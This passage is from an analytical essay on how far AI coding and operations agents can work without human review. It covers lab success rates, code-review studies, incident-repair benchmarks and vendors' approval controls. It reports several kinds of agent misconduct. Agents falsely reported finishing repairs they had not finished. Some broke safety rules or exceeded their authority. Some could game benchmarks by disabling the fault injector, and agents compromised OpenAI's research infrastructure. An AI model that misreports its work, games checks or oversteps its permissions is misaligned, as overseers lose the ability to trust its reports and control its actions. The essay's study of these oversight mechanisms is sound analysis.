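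Each of these choices could bias the result. If a third of sessions had unclear outcomes and all of them were failures, the success rate would fall from 46% to 31%. Researchers also tend to delegate tasks they expect an agent to complete, so the success rate on all their work would be lower. In September, high-level planning was still a tiny part of what agents produced.

Success depends heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run and 25% of jobs writing the code that serves models to users. Monitoring resembles the first part of an on-call engineer's job, but customers depend much more directly on serving code. OpenAI's serving code has to be extremely fast and run on a huge number of chips, so an agent that fails at it might still be able to handle the code for a shop's checkout. Even so, a company whose agents fail three quarters of these tasks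 isn't ready to let them change its main product unsupervised.

Agents do seem to be replacing human help with technical support at OpenAI. Several teams there have held office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts have also fallen in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI doesn't think the questions moved to another channel run by people.

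### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, thinks figures like these show that benchmark forecasts are badly wrong. He was already sceptical that AI would rapidly improve itself when he wrote *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). At 80% success, he found that the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's, but he estimated the benchmark-based horizons himself from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

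For the best models of 1 September, the benchmark method gave a horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, since METR had stopped publishing comparable figures by then. But the gap is large even without the extrapolation, because the last 80% horizon METR measured, 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview, is about 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

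Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks would predict. OpenAI's March and October figures allow a rough check. Treating the two groups of tasks as if they all took 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middles of their ranges on a logarithmic scale, and fitting METR's curve to the success rates gives:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
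|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 80% success, this result matches Naam's in both the length of the time horizon and its slow growth. At 50% success, the horizon is far shorter than on METR's tasks but has been growing almost as fast. The 80% figures are uncertain because they come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. Rounding alone could put October's figure anywhere from 12 to 21 minutes.

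If the 80% horizon doubled every 5 months from now on, it would reach about 10 hours by the end of 2028, enough for most individual changes to a program. If it took 19 months to double, it would still be under 45 minutes by then.

### Are the tasks alike?

METR and OpenAI measure different kinds of task. METR's tasks are self-contained and precisely described, whereas an OpenAI researcher's request may be one vague sentence about a system that only two colleagues understand.

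The task lengths may not be comparable either, because METR times people who are new to the code. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a task listed as two hours might have taken one of METR's testers eight hours. That would explain a fourfold difference, but not a 33-fold one.

One objection to Naam's comparison is that some tasks are impossible. Suppose that 15% of requests can't succeed because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. An agent that completed 90% of the rest would succeed 77% of the time overall (0.85 × 0.9). If it did equally well on tasks of every length, it would have no 80% horizon, even though it was very good. A few such requests could explain why the 80% horizon is so short and has barely changed. Nobody has measured how often OpenAI's researchers would have succeeded at the same requests, so it's hard to tell how much of the gap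 is due to the agents. But an agent working alone would have to recognise an impossible request and say so, and OpenAI's success rate doesn't show whether it does.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Anthropic reports that in May its agents succeeded without correction in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended problems, up 50 percentage points in six months. That is well above anything OpenAI reported for multi-hour tasks in October. However, Anthropic sorts its sessions by difficulty instead of length, and it uses Claude to judge whether Claude succeeded. Naam complains that the company hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, and outsiders can't test this objection properly until it does.

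Staff also hand over harder work as models improve. In September OpenAI said that its researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks than before. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because a three-hour job in October may be vaguer than one in March. If so, the agents have improved more than the success rates show. OpenAI also tightened security in July and August after agents compromised its research infrastructure. The new restrictions might have made some jobs harder for agents in the same months that Naam found slow growth.

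OpenAI could test this by giving its newest model a few hundred of the requests its researchers made in March, with the code as it was then, and having people compare the new results with the original ones without knowing which model produced which. If the new model did much better on the old requests than the published figures suggest, the slow growth Naam describes would be mostly due to requests getting harder. If it didn't, forecasts based on benchmarks would need much later dates for work inside AI companies, and probably even later dates for everyone else.

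## Records from the wider software industry

Ordinary companies have less computing power and older systems than AI companies do, and they must follow more outside rules. Nearly all of their developers now use AI, and it writes a growing share of their code. The amount of software they finish has grown much less, mainly because people still read the code and send a lot of it back.

### How many people use AI, and how much code it writes

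Google's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), the annual report of its DORA research programme, found that 95% of nearly 5,000 respondents relied on AI and more than 80% thought it made them more productive. According to Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025), only 24% trusted AI "a lot" or "a great deal", while 30% trusted it a little or not at all. People can use a tool they distrust if they check its output, so near-universal use is weak evidence of unattended use. The survey also dates from June and July 2025, before most of today's agents existed.

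A newer survey suggests that the benefits have become less obvious to developers. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that 26% of developers surveyed by Atlassian said AI saved them ten or more hours a week, down from 68% a year earlier. The tools probably haven't got worse in that time, but developers may have forgotten how long the work used to take, or may now spend the saved hours checking what agents produce.

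Estimates of how much code AI writes still range widely. Amplifying found an agent's mark on 21% of public pull requests, while developers told DX that AI wrote 51.9% of their code. The true figure for ordinary companies is probably between the two, because agents' marks are easy to remove and developers may overstate AI's share.

### The review bottleneck

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed code from the first edit to the finished job, using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The August version of the paper covers 718 firms and about 300 million events between January 2021 and March 2026. These events include code changes, meetings and entries in Jira, where teams list their jobs as "issues".

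Chen and Stratton used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares firms that adopted agents at different times. If one firm starts using agents in March and a similar firm waits until October, they use the second firm's record from March to October to estimate what would have happened at the first without agents. This works only if the two firms would otherwise have developed in the same way. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots take, which has little to do with a firm's growth. The result would still be biased if, for instance, new engineering managers tended to buy agents and reorganise their teams in the same month.

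Headlines in October, such as Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article, presented the study as showing more code and no more finished work. But Chen and Stratton revised the paper on 14 November, and Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports somewhat different results:

| After a firm adopts agents | August version | November version |
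|---|---|---|
| Firms, and end of the data | 718, March 2026 | 655, August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved Jira issues | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Delay in review | +49% (average review time) | +56.1% (submission to approval) |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

Resolved issues are the measure of finished work, because a team marks an issue as resolved once the code is in production. The new estimate is above the August version's upper limit of a 12% increase. Better agents in the spring and summer could explain the higher estimate, though the sample of firms also changed. Even on the new figures, finished work grew only about a third as much as code did.

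Counting issues would also understate the gain if issues had become larger. To check, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no sign that the average issue had grown.

The delay seems to come from how much correction the code needs. In the August version, pull requests didn't get bigger, but the share that reviewers sent back for changes rose from 13% to about 25%. Agents may be submitting worse drafts, or reviewers may have become stricter. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that, after AI-written changes caused outages, the engineer's company required senior approval for AI-generated code. Only one senior engineer on the project could approve changes, and that person reviewed the junior engineer's work about once a week.

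Companies can't easily solve this by hiring. Woodruff reports that 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code, compared with 17.2% if firms had picked reviewers at random. Companies instead shifted existing staff toward review, so time spent coding fell by 22.7% and time spent reviewing rose by 43.4%. If the total hours spent on the two stayed the same, review's share rose from about a third to about half.

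AI had not yet replaced many of these human reviewers. Nearly 80% of the firms had used an AI review tool by March, but according to Pipeline Mag, such tools appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests. Ball's claim that code review is "already dead" was wrong about the typical firm in this sample, although it may be true of a few companies like Amp.

The study supports the slow case as a description of 2026, but it also shows how much a company might gain by ending human review. In Chen and Stratton's simulation of the next five years, output rises by 57.8% (roughly 10% a year) if review continues at its present pace and by 341.4% (roughly 35% a year) if review speeds up as much as coding. A company whose competitors grow at the faster rate will find it hard to keep reading every change.

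### Where the gains disappear

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using such tools. Developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents ended up with these multiples of their earlier output:

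| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Most of the growth in commits came from tools that a person was using at the time. Autonomous agents, which work without a developer watching, raised commits only from 2.4x to 2.8x, or by about 17%.

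To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues model each stage of the work as a combination of what arrives from the previous stage and human effort. Their estimated elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. Zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. If both count equally at the start, the output of one stage is

Y = (½ × X^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

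Here X is the amount of material arriving from the previous stage and H is human effort, each relative to its level before AI. The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. If H stays at 1, doubling X raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited X raises it by only 26%. Doubling both X and H doubles output. The equal weights are only for illustration, but with any weights, a fixed amount of human effort limits what better coding agents can add.

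An AI that could do the reviewing would remove that limit. The 0.25 measures how poorly tools from 2022 to early 2026 replaced people at the later stages, so it could change quickly with better models.

Even released software may not find users. In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after release hasn't. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people haven't discovered them.

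These records also leave out software that companies build for their own use, which never appears in an app store and may be where agents help most. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey with 1,719 responses from May and June 2026, in which 32% said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the tool with agents. The survey doesn't show how much spending these tools replaced or how well they work.

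Other companies have hit the same limits. O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* cites CircleCI data on 28 million automated build-and-test runs, which show that activity has grown a lot on private copies of code but is flat or falling on the shared version. It also reports that Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code at Anthropic, named verification and security as new bottlenecks for her team, alongside code review.

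### Does the extra code break more often?

DORA's research links AI use to faster but less stable software delivery, meaning that more releases fail or need urgent repair. RedMonk notes that the 2024 report linked AI use to slower delivery and the 2025 report to faster delivery, while the link with instability remained. These are correlations in survey answers, so teams that adopt AI eagerly might have taken more risks even without it.

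In May 2026 DORA published another report, on the return on investment in AI. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), the report describes productivity falling for one to three months after adoption and then rising. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026) says the report's model raises the share of changes that fail in production from 5% to 6%. The number of changes also grows. If a team goes from 100 changes a month to 130, its monthly failures rise from 5 to 7.8, or by 56%.

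This is close to the nearly 60% rise in monthly incidents quoted in the same post. The post also quotes a 242% rise in incidents per pull request. The two figures can describe the same teams only if their number of pull requests fell by more than half (1.6 ÷ 3.42 = 0.47). The larger figure should carry little weight until someone explains the difference.

Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer. The firms they studied may have better review than most, since they pay to analyse their engineering. Bug reports are also a poor substitute for a record of outages. Careful review may be keeping bugs down, which would make dropping it risky.

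*Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) compared 6,774 merged pull requests from AI agents with 5,044 from people in the same open-source projects. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of agents' changes would. The agent that made the original change also wrote 69.6% of the fixes to agents' work, though someone or something still had to notice the faults.

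Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers and found that their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. Reviews changed in the same way in projects without agents, so it isn't clear that agents were the cause. At Chen and Stratton's firms, reviews changed in the opposite direction. Perhaps open-source volunteers, who have no manager to assign them more reviewing time, handled the extra code by reading less of it.

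InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) says Spotify responded to the extra changes by revising its testing, its monitoring and its ability to undo releases. Such automatic safeguards make each human approval less important, because a bad change does less harm if software can detect and undo it within minutes.

### Two rewrites in days and months

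Two projects this year went far faster than these averages suggest. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust, which automatically rules out many kinds of memory error. Claude ported about 535,000 lines in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

That is nearly 49,000 lines a day. Reading all the code once, at 500 lines an hour, would take about 1,070 hours, or 27 working weeks. The engineer can't have reviewed it all in the usual way, and must have relied mainly on tests and other automatic checks.

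*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer directed most of the work, with support from a team. That engineer estimated that the AI cost about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and thought the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. At $200,000 a year each, five engineers would have cost $1 million to $2 million over that time.

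Rewriting an existing program suits agents because the old version already defines what the new one should do. An agent can translate one part, run the tests, compare the result with the original and try again until they match. A faithful copy keeps even the original's faults, so if the old checkout drops vouchers when the address changes, the new one does too. Many agents can work on different parts at once, and nobody has to work out what customers want. A rewrite is therefore an unusually large verifiable task, meaning one whose result software can check automatically.

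A new product has no original to copy, so someone has to choose its features, discover that users misunderstand some of them, and change the plan. Tests can't show that the plan was wrong. They also miss behaviour that nobody thought to test, which may matter to customers years later. Sumner and GitHub had reasons to publicise a success, since Anthropic owns Bun and GitHub sells Copilot. Companies whose rewrites failed have probably published less about them.

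The rewrites are still strong evidence that a company with good tests can accept hundreds of thousands of lines of code without anyone reading them all. The lack of a reliable check is therefore a bigger obstacle to releasing unreviewed code than the amount of code.

### Is AI a normal technology?

Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Researchers can improve a model quickly, but the economy changes only as fast as companies turn the model into products, people learn to use them, and organisations change their structures and rules. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came almost forty years later, after they had rearranged the factory floor around electric power.

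Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to trust AI with risky work only as fast as they gain experience with it. As this happens, they expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. Applied to software, this forecast is close to the slow case.

Surveys of companies so far support Narayanan and Kapoor. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69% of their firms used AI. Nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years, and on average they used AI themselves for only 1.5 hours a week. The survey covered firms of every kind, so software teams have presumably adopted AI faster. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces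 around it. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this, and the finding comes from a company with an interest in rapid adoption.

People who expect faster change point to revenue and uptake. The leading AI developer's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, which is very unusual for such a large business. DX's figure for AI-written code nearly doubled in one quarter. A software team can start using agents without rebuilding any physical plant, and agents can do some of the reorganising themselves, such as writing missing tests. New companies can build their working methods around agents from the start.

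This reply is convincing about the first two milestones, AI writing most code and AI finishing whole tasks. It's weaker on unreviewed release, because companies can buy more AI while their engineers still check everything it produces. New companies also make up a small part of the total. Gartner forecasts that applications on AI-native platforms will make up 40% of a typical company's software in 2030. Even if that's right, growth at a constant percentage rate would put them at only about 12% at the end of 2028. Most software would still belong to organisations that have to change existing habits.

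Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more useful for predicting when "most software" will be built and run without people than for predicting when the first company will do so.

### Why companies keep a human approver

A company's incentive to keep human review depends partly on the liability rule it faces. Where a customer has to prove negligence, a human approver helps the company show that it took reasonable care, because careful companies normally use human review. The EU's Directive 2024/2853 on product liability instead treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for certain kinds of harm from defects, whether or not they were careless. It is due to cover products sold from 9 December 2026. Under this strict liability, a person's approval offers little protection in itself, and the company is best protected by using whichever reviewer misses the fewest defects. If an AI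 becomes that reviewer, strict liability could speed up the end of human review.

Audit rules are harder to satisfy without a person. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act requires US-listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, so auditors commonly check that someone other than the author approved each change to the relevant systems. An AI approver would have to count as independent of the agent that wrote the code, which is hard to argue if both run on the same model and make the same mistakes.

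Some regulated sectors already allow tools to replace human checks in principle. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires someone other than the developer to carry out the most important checks, but allows a tool to do the equivalent. The company must first show that the tool reliably does what its documentation describes. This is harder to show for a language model than for a conventional checking program, because the model may not give the same answer every time and its supplier may replace it within months. Aircraft makers will probably be among the last to drop human approval.

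Such rules can keep a person's signature on each change long after people have stopped reading the code. An engineer who approves 200 changes in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. The audit records would show a human approval for every change, even though the AI was doing nearly all the checking. Under a strict definition, a company working this way would still have a human step, so a forecast of "no human approval" could turn out wrong there even if human review had effectively ended.

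Old systems give companies a more practical reason to keep people involved. In *‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms’ own code*, Constantin (2026) reports that the vendor DesignVerse found unmanaged agents working on old systems used a firm's own code less than 60% of the time. An agent might write a second voucher calculator because it missed or rejected the first, and the two could later calculate different discounts. Agents also copy bad practices. Viktor Farcic, a host of the DevOps Paradox podcast, points out that an agent that finds unreliable tests in a project will write more of them.

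The Bun and GitHub projects suggest that companies could replace some of these systems more cheaply than before. Many old systems have few tests, though, so somebody must first record what they do. Agents can help by running the old program and noting its behaviour, but someone who knows the business must say which oddities are bugs and which customers rely on.

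## Running cloud systems: tests, deployed agents and outages

A company that releases code without human review still needs a person or an AI agent to repair it when it breaks. Few forecasters have predicted when that work will be automated, but there is now some direct evidence. Researchers have published several tests of agents on broken systems this year, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft all run or sell agents that can change live systems.

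### An incident, from alarm to review

Engineers usually divide an incident into four phases, which InfoQ (2026) lists as paging, mitigation, root cause and postmortem. Suppose the voucher fix goes live at three in the morning and every order fails. Monitoring software pages the on-call engineer, who sees that the failures began a minute after the release and restores the previous version. Customers can order again, so mitigation is finished, though nobody knows yet what was wrong. In the morning the team members find the faulty line, which is the root cause, and write a postmortem explaining what happened and what they will change.

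Engineers restore service before they work out what caused the fault, because every minute of an outage costs sales. An agent can therefore be useful before it has found the cause. But even a simple repair can go wrong. Google Cloud warns that a command may be safe in one state of the system and unsafe in another. If the new release had already converted the shop's stored addresses to a new format, the previous version might not be able to read them.

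Conventional automation can restart programs, add computers and return to the previous version when a new release fails its health checks. Two Google engineers, Stevan Malesevic and Christopher Heiser, write in a blog post that Google sees no need to replace automation that already works, so its agents mostly get cases that used to go to a person. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives the example of a code change that makes a service use its database so inefficiently that the database starts refusing requests. A restart wouldn't help, and someone has to connect the refusals with the code change. A language model can attempt this because it can read logs, code and records of past incidents together.

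At Google, where a person still made the repair, showing on-call engineers an AI's best guess at an incident's cause shortened the average time to mitigation by 10% in A/B tests, Papapanagiotou and colleagues report. Dashboards that an AI assembles for each incident cut that time by about 44%, but only for the incidents they support, which may be easier than the rest.

### Systems that researchers break on purpose

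To test whether an agent can work without a person, researchers run a copy of an application with simulated customers, break something and let the agent try to fix it. The first results were poor. *ITBench* (Jha, 2025) reported that agents using the best models of the time resolved 11.4% of its site reliability scenarios.

By May 2026 those problems had become fairly easy for agents. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) moved 34 problems from ITBench and a similar benchmark, AIOpsLab, into its own test system, where the best agent fixed the problem in 83.3% of its attempts. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the set of problems and the checks both changed.

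ITBench counts a repair as successful when the alert clears, and AIOpsLab when every service is up. Clark and colleagues point out that a loop that restarts programs can pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems without fixing the defect. In both benchmarks, an agent could also find the program that the benchmark uses to cause the fault and switch it off, which isn't possible in a real outage.

SREGym hides that program and counts a repair only if the fault is gone and the system is healthy. It has 90 problems, and the best agent repaired 78.5%. No agent both correctly diagnosed and repaired the fault in more than 60.7% of its attempts. On 13 problems with kinds of failure that the older benchmarks lacked, the leading agent did both only 28.2% of the time. That figure is unreliable, since the same agent scored 48.7% when the researchers added unrelated disturbances, which should have made the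 problems harder.

The agents' failures on the new problems are more informative than their scores. When a disk intermittently returned errors, every agent blamed the application and none suggested checking the disk. Agents also struggled with metastable failures, in which an overload outlasts whatever triggered it. For example, if thousands of requests time out and every customer's browser tries again, the retries can keep the system overloaded indefinitely. These failures had two interacting causes, and the agents usually found one but never both.

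The agents were better at fixing failures than at explaining them. After a wrong diagnosis, they still fixed the problem 22% to 62% of the time, sometimes because they noticed that the failure had persisted and tried again. Fixing a failure without knowing its cause is acceptable in an emergency, but someone still has to find the cause before the failure returns. OpenRCA, an older benchmark, tests only whether agents can find the cause of failures in recorded data. On a newer test of the same skill, Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), every frontier model scored below 50% in May.

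### Agents that stop too soon

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest recent test of single repairs. Its 20 tasks use three realistic applications, including an online shop, and give the agent an hour. The agent passes if the repaired service stays healthy for three minutes under fresh traffic, the repair lasts (for example, through a restart), and the agent has changed nothing outside its permitted scope. The best configuration, using GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3% of the time. That is close to the 70% that METR's curve implied for an average incident at Google, although the curve was for an older model and different work.

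Agents often found the right repair quickly, but that wasn't always enough to pass. Half of their first correct actions came within 3.3 minutes, and in 55% of all attempts the agent carried out every step of the reference solution. Only 59% of those attempts passed. In about half of those that failed, the agent declared success while the system was still unhealthy, often because the fault had left behind a backlog or duplicated records. In most of the rest, the agent broke a safety rule, sometimes by changing a setting again after fixing it.

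Partial repairs were worse. In 549 of the 595 attempts where the agent carried out only some of the necessary steps, it reported that it had finished. Letting models reason for longer hardly helped. The pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost rose to 2.3 times as much.

These false reports decide whether an agent saves any time. Suppose an engineer takes 30 minutes to end an average outage. An agent goes first, and 64% of the time it ends the outage in 5 minutes. If it recognises its failures after 10 minutes and then pages the engineer, the average outage lasts

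0.64 × 5 + 0.36 × (10 + 30) = 17.6 minutes

If it reports success instead and nobody looks for an hour, the average is

0.64 × 5 + 0.36 × (60 + 30) = 35.6 minutes

An agent with the same success rate can either nearly halve the outage or make it longer. A company could protect itself with a separate check that real orders are going through again, which needs no AI. But the check wouldn't catch a repair that works now and fails at the next restart.

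Real operations also involve several faults at once. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) put agents in charge of an application for 90 minutes and injected about 60 faults, with around six active at a time. For each fault, an agent earns a third of a point for connecting it with its alarms, another third for also finding the cause, and the last third for also completing the repair while the fault is active. The best method scored 41.3 out of 100, and agents almost never finished a repair in time. An agent could score 41.3 by connecting 80% of the faults with their alarms, finding the cause of 44% and repairing none.

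This test is much more intense than a normal night. Faults lasted only 4 to 12 minutes, and the agent got a turn every two minutes. One of the two models used, Kimi K2.5, was the weakest in SREGym, so we can't infer from this result what the best models can do. But the result does show that an agent that scores well on isolated incidents may not do as well when several happen in one night.

| Benchmark | What counts as success | Best score |
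|---|---|---|
| ITBench, 2025 | The alert clears | 11.4% |
| ITBench-AA, May 2026 | The agent names the cause | Below 50% |
| SREGym, May 2026 | The fault is gone and the system is healthy | 78.5% |
| SRE-Marathon, September 2026 | Alarms connected, cause found and repair made in time | 41.3 points out of 100 |
| Incident-Arena, October 2026 | The service stays healthy, the repair lasts and nothing else changes | 64.3% |

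Few of these tests include a human score. Fu and colleagues cite one that does, DBA-Bench, in which database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios and the best automated system repaired 17.9%. They also cite a study in which agents given underspecified instructions exceeded their authority in more than half of runs. Both studies date from July, and agents may have improved since. All of these benchmarks cover repair much better than the rest of cloud operation. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes deploying and migrating systems, but has only 12 tasks so far.

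Nobody has a reliable figure for how fast AI is getting better at running cloud systems. On Incident-Arena, averaged over all reasoning settings, Anthropic's Opus models improved from 36% to 54% in one generation, while OpenAI's Sol models improved only from 37% to 39%, though the price halved. If the odds of success kept growing at the Opus rate, six more generations would raise the best configuration from 64.3% to about 99%. At the Sol rate, it would reach 75%. Six generations by the end of 2028 is plausible, and the accelerated and slow cases both fall between those two figures.

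### How Google's agent earns permission

AI Operator has worked on thousands of real incidents at Google and already repairs minor ones without approval. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't give its success rate or the share of incidents it resolved alone, but they describe in detail how Google decides what to let it do.

A new agent at Google starts by proposing repairs that an engineer must approve. Before it can act alone on a particular kind of incident, it must succeed consistently over time on examples that human experts have verified. Google collects these examples during normal work. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, software suggests a precise description of the repair, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects it. Every night Google tests its agents on recent incidents. An agent that answers "roll back" gets credit only if it also names the exact program and version.

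This method gives agents a track record without risking production systems, but it rewards them for doing what a person did. It would mark down an agent that had a better idea and credit one that matched a person's lucky guess.

It also takes many examples to establish that an agent is safe. If an agent fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, Google would need to see about 300 straight successes, and for 0.1% about 3,000. A company with 20 similar incidents a month would need 15 months to see 300 and more than 12 years to see 3,000. Google and the large cloud providers have enough incidents to test agents this way on common kinds of failure. Nobody has 300 examples of a failure that happens once a decade, so by this standard people will handle rare failures longest, however capable models become.

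Even a trusted agent can't change Google's systems directly. It sends a request to Actus, a separate system that does a dry run of the action, confirms that it relates to an open incident and checks for other actions in progress. Actus also assesses the current risk, because taking a group of servers out of service may be harmless on a quiet night but dangerous at peak time. If the risk looks high, Actus withdraws the agent's permission to act alone and refers the request to an engineer. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that stops every agent's current actions and can block new ones.

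People at Google therefore still approve critical repairs, take over when the agent can't find the cause or reaches its limits, and verify the examples used to decide its permissions. Google Cloud says its engineers want people involved "at the moment" but expect that to change as confidence grows. In Google's *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE*, Zelesko describes a move from human-centred work to work that humans supervise.

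### Two vendors, two defaults

Companies without Google's engineers can rent an operations agent from their cloud provider. AWS sells the Ops Agent, formerly the DevOps Agent, and Microsoft sells the Azure SRE Agent.

According to Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, the AWS agent could only read and recommend until AWS let it make changes on 25 August 2026. The agent proposes the exact operation and the steps for undoing it, and a person has to approve every change. It then gets temporary credentials that work only for that operation. It refuses to delete servers, databases or storage, even with an administrator's approval.

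In August, Takayama tried the agent on two deliberately broken networks. In the first, the agent worked out a repair but couldn't carry it out, because AWS's list of supported actions didn't include reopening the blocked connection. In the second, it added the missing network route after Takayama pressed "Approve", and the application recovered.

Microsoft lets customers remove the approval step by switching its agent from Review mode to Autonomous mode. The agent as a whole starts in Review, but each incident response plan has its own setting, which starts as Autonomous. If a customer creates a plan without changing that setting, the agent repairs systems without asking, provided it has the necessary permissions. Yet Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents. It suggests watching the agent for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous only for the kinds of cases where people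 always approve its proposals.

| | Google's AI Operator | AWS Ops Agent | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without approval | On minor incidents | Never | If the response plan says so, which is the default |
| Advice or rule for serious production incidents | A person approves | A person approves | Microsoft recommends approval |
| Main technical limit | Actus checks every action | AWS's list of supported actions | The permissions a customer grants |

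Four weeks of observation is a weaker test than Google's. If the agent made 20 proposals in that time and all were good, its error rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). With broad permissions, it can also do a lot of damage, because it can run any command in Azure's command-line tool. With read-only permissions, an "autonomous" agent has to ask an administrator before it can restart a service, so an administrator must be available at any hour.

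These defaults show that a company can already set a minor service to run with nobody on call, and some small companies probably have. The defaults also show that vendors are far from recommending this for systems that customers depend on.

AWS is trying to reduce how often agents have to wait for human approval. Its Greenlight service, which went into preview on 1 December, turns a company's rules for an agent into logical statements and uses mathematical proof to check that the agent can't break them, according to *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026). Such a proof could guarantee that an agent never deletes a database or touches the payment system, but not that a permitted action is the right one. An agent might obey every rule and still restart a healthy service while the broken one stays down.

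### Fifty-three minutes a year

A year has 525,600 minutes, so a service with a 99.99% target can be down for about 53 of them. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes a year without human review, 0.1% of them cause an outage, and each outage lasts 10 minutes:

10,000 × 0.001 × 10 = 100 minutes

The company has used nearly twice its error budget even though 99.9% of the changes were fine. To stay within the budget just by improving the quality of its changes, it would need to cut their failure rate to about 0.05%, or lower if anything else went wrong.

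Staged release is a cheaper solution. The company gives each change to 1% of customers first, and software restores the old version if errors rise. If it takes 5 minutes to notice and undo a bad change, 1% of customers are affected for 5 minutes. That counts as 0.05 minutes of downtime if the company measures downtime by the share of requests that fail. Faults that appear only after this first stage still reach everyone and last 10 minutes.

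| Changes a year | Bad changes caught in the first stage | Downtime |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | None, because everyone gets them at once | 100 minutes |
| 10,000 | 90% | 10.5 minutes |
| 10,000 | 99% | 1.5 minutes |
| 40,000 | 90% | 42 minutes |

Almost all the remaining downtime comes from faults that escape the first stage, so noticing more of them helps much more than undoing them faster. The last row assumes the fourfold increase in changes that Google is aiming for, which takes up most of the budget again.

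This method works better for large services. In 5 minutes, a shop with 1,000 orders an hour would see fewer than one order from 1% of its customers, which is too few to show whether the checkout works. It would have to test the change on more customers or wait longer, and either would let a bad change affect more orders.

Rollback also gets harder as changes become more frequent. A company that makes 40,000 changes a year releases between four and five an hour. If it discovers a fault after six hours, rolling back would also remove about 27 later changes, one of which might be a security fix. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem". They recommend switches that turn off a single feature, and agents that quickly write a correction instead of rolling back. Using agents this way puts more unreviewed code into production during an emergency, which is a reasonable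 risk only if their corrections are much better than the code that caused the problem.

The calculation assumes that every failure is short and reversible. The best-known accidents with agents weren't.

### Kiro, Replit and a night at Amazon

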